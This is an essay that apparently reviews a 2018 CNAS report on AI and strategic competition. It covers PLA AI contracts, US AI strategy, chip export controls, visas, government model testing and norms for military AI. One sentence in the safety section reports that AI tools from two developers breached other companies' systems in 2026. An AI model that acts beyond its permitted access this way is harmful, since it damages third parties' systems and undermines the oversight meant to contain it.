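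The best evidence that military-civil fusion works comes from McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*. They collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024, and studied the 338 organisations that won at least two. Of these, 243 were companies that report no state ownership, two-thirds of which were founded after 2010. These companies won 764 contracts, more than state-owned firms or research institutions did. They also won about 61% of the recorded contracts they bid for, almost the same share as state-owned firms, although the notices name only the three most competitive bidders.

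State-owned firms still won more by value, with contracts worth $242.9 million against $100.8 million for companies without declared state ownership. Their average contract was more than four times as large. The most successful state-owned firm, China Electronics Technology Group, won 90 contracts. Among the companies without declared state ownership, only iFlytek Digital won 20 or more, and it has close ties to iFlytek, a member of the original "national team".

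The disclosed contracts totaled $535.5 million over two years, a tiny part of Chinese military spending. McFaul and colleagues add that many of the private-looking companies almost certainly have indirect links to the state, and that it is unclear whether fusion policy caused the pattern. China has many more AI companies than it used to, and some would probably have bid for military work without the policy. Kania, who co-wrote the 2018 report, also gave a more cautious account of fusion in a 2021 report with Lorand Laskai.

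Direct contact between the PLA and the leading AI laboratories is harder to document. The two House committees reported that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited the Beijing headquarters of Z.ai (also called Zhipu) several times, most recently in August 2026. According to IANS, the committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the PLA and the company, but did not say what the visitors discussed.

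Open-weight models make such contacts less important. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on computers in the United States and told the committees that it had neither paid a Chinese developer nor signed an agreement with one. A PLA unit can also run an open-weight model without dealing with its developer, so military use of a Chinese model is weak evidence that the developer is cooperating with the military.

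Whether China has an edge also depends on how closely American technology companies work with the Pentagon. In 2018 CNAS could point to a cultural divide between the Pentagon and Silicon Valley, and Google had just decided not to renew its Project Maven contract after employees protested. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Their combined ceiling of $800 million exceeds the disclosed value of all the PLA contracts in the CSET data, though the Pentagon may spend less than that and the Chinese figures exclude secret work.

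The PLA also makes it harder for new companies to bid. Probasco and colleagues point out that many of its requests require bidders to have operated for at least three years, whereas the Pentagon and NATO run programmes to work with start-ups. American companies remain freer to refuse military work, which may still give Beijing an advantage. But the PLA's many small suppliers do not give it better models than the Pentagon can buy, and the word "significant" is hard to justify with contract data from only one of the two countries.

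### Two builders and many users

CNAS forecast a "much more multipolar" contest and thought that a range of countries besides the United States and China could use AI to gain power. It also mentioned the opposite prediction by Kai-Fu Lee, an investor and former head of Google China, who expected a "duopoly" of those two countries.

Lee was right about who builds the most capable models, since only Chinese laboratories come close to the American leaders. But a country can build AI that supports military decisions without training a frontier model, and CNAS was right about who uses AI in war. Probasco and colleagues give Israel's Gospel and Lavender, Ukraine's Delta and the Pentagon's Maven Smart System as examples of such systems.

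Open-weight models also make crime and spying easier. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), an attacker used an open-source hacking tool from China, running on a DeepSeek model, to breach several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026.

But countries that use other people's models depend on whoever builds them. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Users would keep the models they had already downloaded, but without newer ones they would gradually fall behind. The many militaries that use AI could therefore become more dependent on decisions in Washington and Beijing, which CNAS did not anticipate when it contrasted AI with the two-power space race.

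### Russia and India

CNAS put private investment in AI in Russia at 700 million roubles at the time, and cited a projection that it would reach 28 billion roubles ($500 million) by 2020, a fortyfold rise in about two years. Whatever Russia eventually spent, it has not become a leading developer of AI models.

"Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence" argued that Russia's defence industry "could result in real impact on today's and future battlefields". It cited a Kalashnikov gun module that would identify targets and make decisions, missiles that choose their own direction, and the T-14 tank with its autonomous turret. Several of these claims came from Russian manufacturers and officials, who had reason to exaggerate. In March 2024 Sergei Chemezov, the head of the state arms company Rostec, said that the T-14 was too expensive to use in Ukraine.

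The report's general warning looks sounder than its list of weapons. The Department of Defense reports that the PLA is studying how both sides in Ukraine use AI and unmanned systems. Ukraine, which CNAS did not name among the contenders, lacked Russia's arms industry and budget, but Probasco and colleagues cite it as a case where rapid experimentation improved military capabilities quickly. That supports the 2018 argument that using AI can matter more than inventing it.

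CNAS wrote that India's prospects depended on overcoming shortages of talent, data and money. Its engineering colleges trained too few AI specialists, and its start-ups raised less than $100 million between 2014 and 2017. CNAS also repeated an estimate that AI could add $957 billion to India's economy in 2035, but made no forecast of its own.

The shortage of money has eased somewhat. In March 2024 India's government approved the IndiaAI Mission, with a budget of more than 103 billion rupees (about $1.25 billion) over five years. Part of the budget was for at least 10,000 graphics processors, the kind of chip used to train AI. CNAS had not mentioned computing power among India's shortages. The shortage of data probably matters less now that language models learn largely from the open internet, though material in India's many languages is a separate problem. Talent is the hardest of the three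 to judge, because a country can produce many engineers and still lose the best to employers abroad.

### Small, rich states

CNAS suggested that AI "may provide the largest relative edge" to countries such as Israel and Singapore. They have capital and advanced technology sectors but few people, and AI lets an employer or an army replace labour with capital.

Israel fits the military half of this argument, since its Gospel and Lavender systems help select targets, work that would otherwise take many intelligence analysts. But the claim was about relative gains, and these two systems do not show that Israel has gained more than larger countries that also use AI. For Singapore the argument was mainly economic, and it would hold if AI raised output per worker there more than elsewhere.

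The reasoning also has a gap that has become more important since 2018. Replacing labour with capital helps a small country use AI, but training a frontier model takes so much capital that high wealth per person is not enough. Israel and Singapore can afford to adopt AI early, but they still have to get the most capable general models from abroad.

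## The strategy recommended to Washington and what became of it

In 2018, CNAS regarded the United States as a leader in AI but criticized the federal government for having no national strategy. The Obama administration had issued three papers on AI in its final months, and some of the CNAS authors had argued that China, but not the United States, was now following the principles in them.

CNAS thought the best argument for a national approach was the gap between inventing AI and using it. Closing that gap would also take government rules, for example on self-driving cars.

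### The Sputnik warning

CNAS feared that Washington would not act until a shock forced it to, and that this "Sputnik moment" might come too late, "when China already has a decisive edge". The report illustrates the point with the Soviet spaceflight, which it misdates to 1958. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, an uncrewed satellite, in October 1957, and Congress responded in 1958 by creating NASA and funding science teaching. The correct dates support the argument better, because they show how quickly a shock can change policy.

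Many people thought the moment had come in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a free model that rivalled OpenAI's o1 at reasoning. A week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and President Trump called it a wake-up call.

If so, it came before China had a decisive edge. Some experts put the American lead at three years or more in 2022, according to Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, and R1 was the most notable step in reducing it to months. Washington had also begun to act well before R1. It restricted chip exports and began subsidising chip factories in 2022, issued an executive order on AI in 2023, and published worldwide licensing rules for AI chips days before R1's release.

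A second shock followed in July 2026, when new models from Moonshot and Alibaba seemed to cut the American lead to weeks, though official tests of other Chinese models that year had found a lag of months. Chow lists three questions that Washington then faced. The 2018 recommendations touch on only one of them, how tightly to control access to the best American models. The other two were whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models in the United States and how to get other countries to adopt American AI.

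### The eleven recommendations

Most of the recommendations are so broad that almost any active government would have followed some of them. Several were already under way in Congress or the Pentagon in July 2018, so a match with later policy is weak evidence that the report influenced it.

| Area | What CNAS asked for | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | A national AI strategy | Several since 2019, with a sharp change in 2025 |
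| Research and development | An updated research plan, and another for national security | General plan updated in 2019 and 2023 |
| Funding | More money for security research that companies won't fund | Higher, but far below later proposals |
| Acquisitions | Faster use of AI tools across government | Largely happening, mostly with commercial models |
| Safety | More spending on reliable AI, and mock attacks on systems before use | Voluntary tests, mainly of hacking skills |
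| Metrics | Tracking of AI capabilities and their spread worldwide | Begun, then mostly withdrawn from public view |
| Education | Science teaching, trade schools and help for workers | Partial; a 2025 order promotes AI in schools |
| Immigration | Policies that attract top AI talent and keep it | Mostly not followed |
| Data | Rules on collecting and using data | Piecemeal; a 2025 rule limits bulk transfers to China |
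| Competition | Protection of inventions, export limits and investment screening | Followed, with reversals |
| Norms | American leadership on responsible military AI | Followed in 2023, weaker since |

### From no strategy to several

Trump signed an executive order on American leadership in AI in February 2019, less than seven months after CNAS published its report. The order directed agencies to give AI priority in their research budgets, open federal data and computers to researchers, and train workers, but provided no new money. Others had also called for a national strategy. Jim Mattis, then defence secretary, urged one in a memo to Trump in May 2018, and the White House held an AI summit that month.

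Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in August 2018. CNAS could not have suggested it, because the report describes the bill that Representative Elise Stefanik had already introduced, but the commission's vice-chair, Robert Work, had written the preface to the first report in the CNAS series. The commission's final report, from March 2021, was far more specific than the 2018 recommendations. It proposed doubling non-defence spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. Congress has funded far less.

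President Biden's 2023 executive order put more weight on safety and required developers of the largest models to report their test results. Trump revoked it on returning to office in January 2025. The AI Action Plan of July 2025, with more than 90 measures on innovation, infrastructure and diplomacy, comes closest to what CNAS recommended. But CNAS had said any successful strategy must confront bias in algorithms, while the plan called for the government's standards agency to remove references to diversity and misinformation from its guidance on AI risk.

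The main documents of 2026 are narrower. An executive order in June dealt largely with AI's hacking abilities. Another, in September, renamed AI "Super Intelligence", or SI, and several agencies and rules have new names as a result. *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) shows officials promoting the change even during a nationwide grounding of flights.

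Coordination remains poor. CNAS wanted the White House science office to lead a government-wide effort. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes two other offices competing for control in June 2026. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thought Cairncross lacked urgency. In November the Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, announced a major chip rule and, unusually, said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it (BIS, 2026).

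### Investment screening and chip controls

CNAS called for reform of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of American companies for security risks. Members of Congress had introduced a reform bill in November 2017, and the House approved the final text the day after CNAS published. Trump signed it in August 2018. The law let the committee review smaller stakes in companies with critical technology or sensitive personal data, in addition to the deals it could already examine, which were those that gave a foreign buyer control. A companion law gave export controls a permanent legal basis and required the Commerce Department to identify emerging technologies that needed them.

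The most important use of export controls came in October 2022, when the Bureau restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the machines for making advanced chips. CNAS had named compute as a source of national power and had recommended limits on "sensitive technologies", but it had not proposed controls on chips. The national commission came closer in 2021, when it urged the United States, Japan and the Netherlands to restrict chipmaking machines jointly. Allen commented on the controls from outside government.

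Since 2022 the government has tightened and loosened the controls several times. Nvidia designed the H800 chip for China to fall just under the first limits. The Bureau restricted the H800 a year later, but DeepSeek used H800s to train the model on which it built R1. R1 is therefore poor evidence of whether strict controls work.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up worldwide licensing tiers for AI chips and controlled exports of some models' weights (their trained parameters). Industry and allies protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The administration blocked sales to China of a weaker Nvidia chip, the H20, in April 2025, then allowed them that summer in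 return for 15% of the revenue. In December 2025 Trump agreed to allow sales of the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the government.

A rule of 19 November 2026 tightened the controls again by limiting how much computing power data centres can rent to Chinese companies without a licence. Exporters must get a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre above the limit. The rule also covers customers headquartered in Macau or in other countries under an American arms embargo.

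According to Morrison Foerster, the rule makes evasion harder by counting data centres that share work over a network as one, so an operator can't stay under the limit by dividing a Chinese customer's work among them. A later change of use can also require a licence, even if the chips' current owner took no part in the original sale. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

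The same rule abolished the 2025 control on model weights. This fits the 2018 argument that trained models are easy to copy but the compute needed to create them is not, because controls work best on things that are hard to copy. Without that control, keeping the best American models out of foreign hands depends more on the companies' own security.

### Visas for AI researchers

CNAS recommended an immigration policy that would attract the world's best AI researchers to the United States and encourage them to stay. In 2021, the national commission proposed green cards for all foreign students who earn science or engineering doctorates at American universities. The House passed a similar measure in February 2022, but negotiators dropped it from the final CHIPS and Science Act.

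Presidents have since changed visa policy where they could without Congress. In 2022 the Biden administration clarified how scientists could qualify for the O-1A visa, which is for people of "extraordinary ability" and has no annual limit. In his 2023 executive order on AI, Biden also told agencies to speed up visas for AI specialists, but Trump revoked the order.

In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new petitions for H-1B visas, the main route for skilled workers, initially for a year. A leading laboratory can pay that for a researcher it badly wants, but many start-ups and universities can't. Official guidance exempted most people who move from a student visa to an H-1B inside the country, which protects many researchers with American doctorates. In early 2026 the government began to favour better-paid applicants in the annual H-1B lottery. That helps the established stars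 CNAS had in mind but hurts junior researchers who might have become stars later.

Two of the eleven recommendations, openness to talent and protection from theft, also conflict, and CNAS did not say which should come first. In 2020 Trump barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to organisations that support military-civil fusion, and Biden kept the ban. It may protect American technology, but it turns away people from one of the largest sources of AI talent.

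### Who tests the models

The government now has an office that does much of what CNAS wanted under "metrics" and "safety". The Commerce Department set it up as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, on Biden's instructions. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025, dropping the word "safety" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). At the time, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security".

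CAISI's new mandate included assessing American and rival AI systems and the adoption of foreign AI, which is very close to the 2018 recommendation. The clearest example of this work is its measurement of the gap between Chinese and American models, fitted to results from 35 models on 16 tests. CAISI has published much less on how far AI has spread, which CNAS also wanted to track.

CAISI's work seemed to be expanding in May 2026. It agreed with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, and renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). But the White House had already removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because of hostility to his former employer, Anthropic. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* adds that the Commerce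 Department deleted its web page about the new agreements without explanation. Britain's equivalent of CAISI has almost six times its funding and more than three times its staff.

In June officials told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews while the government carried out that month's executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites The Wall Street Journal. Some publication continued, since the joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 covers a model released in July. Chris Fall, who replaced Burns, resigned that month after three months in the job (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*).

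By November CAISI had become CAISSI, with "Super Intelligence" added to its name. It had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, which raised doubts about their independence (PBS News' *AP sources*, 2026).

The National Security Agency (NSA) now holds much of the authority. Under the June order, it helps set a classified threshold for dangerous hacking ability and decides which models exceed it. The government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access before they give such a model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges against it, so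 no qualified outsider can catch its mistakes. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, which have the necessary clearances and take no money from developers.

Outsiders know little about how the tests work. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House finalised them in August but had not published the framework by 10 September. The White House later refused to hand over key documents despite an agreement that followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. CNAS wanted measurement to prevent strategic surprise. Secret results can still do that for officials, but they are of little use to Congress, allies or companies that have to decide which models to trust.

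### Was there a race to the bottom in safety?

CNAS warned that countries and companies that expected large gains from being first might neglect safety, and that accidents would follow. American policy in 2025 fits this warning well. In February, Vice President JD Vance said that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety", and the administration planned to dismiss probationary staff at the AI Safety Institute (Axios, 2025, *How AI safety is dying in government*). Axios later described the policy of that period as rapid innovation without guardrails to beat China, the motive CNAS had predicted.

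There have also been accidents. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The disclosures alone do not show that haste was to blame, since careful developers can have accidents too.

The events of 2026 count against the warning. Competition sharpened in July, when the American lead seemed to shrink to weeks, yet the White House finalised its hacking tests within a fortnight. In September the heads of companies including Anthropic, Google and Meta met Trump, who announced a voluntary safety pact (TechSpot, 2026, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*). When officials can see a danger clearly, such as a model that breaks into computers, it can apparently outweigh the wish to go faster.

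This reversal covers only part of what CNAS meant by safety, which was whether systems are reliable, explainable and hard for an enemy to manipulate. A model could fall well below the NSA's threshold for hacking ability and still fail badly in a command post. The pact is also self-regulation, so companies can abandon it when it becomes a burden. The United States moved towards weaker AI safety in 2025 and has since partly reversed course, mainly on hacking.

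### Rules for military AI

The later work of Horowitz, a CNAS author, matters most in the area of norms. He wrote the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the US government presented in The Hague in February 2023. A Pentagon advisory board had also pursued norms, proposing ethical principles for military AI in 2019, and the department adopted a version of them in 2020.

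States that endorse the declaration agree to test military AI throughout its life, train the people who use it, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and keep the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. The declaration is not legally binding, and nobody checks compliance. The first version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The final text of November 2023 omitted this, but Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on a similar principle a year later.

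By the end of 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, including the United States but not China or Russia. This roughly matches CNAS's recommendation that Washington work with "like-minded allies". The weakness of this approach is that it does not bind the armed forces that worry those allies most.

American leadership has since faded. At a February 2026 summit on military AI in Spain, 35 of the 85 countries attending signed a joint statement on responsible use, but the United States and China declined. The 2023 commitments still give officers and engineers in the endorsing countries a common standard to cite, but the United States, which wrote them, is no longer doing much to win new supporters.
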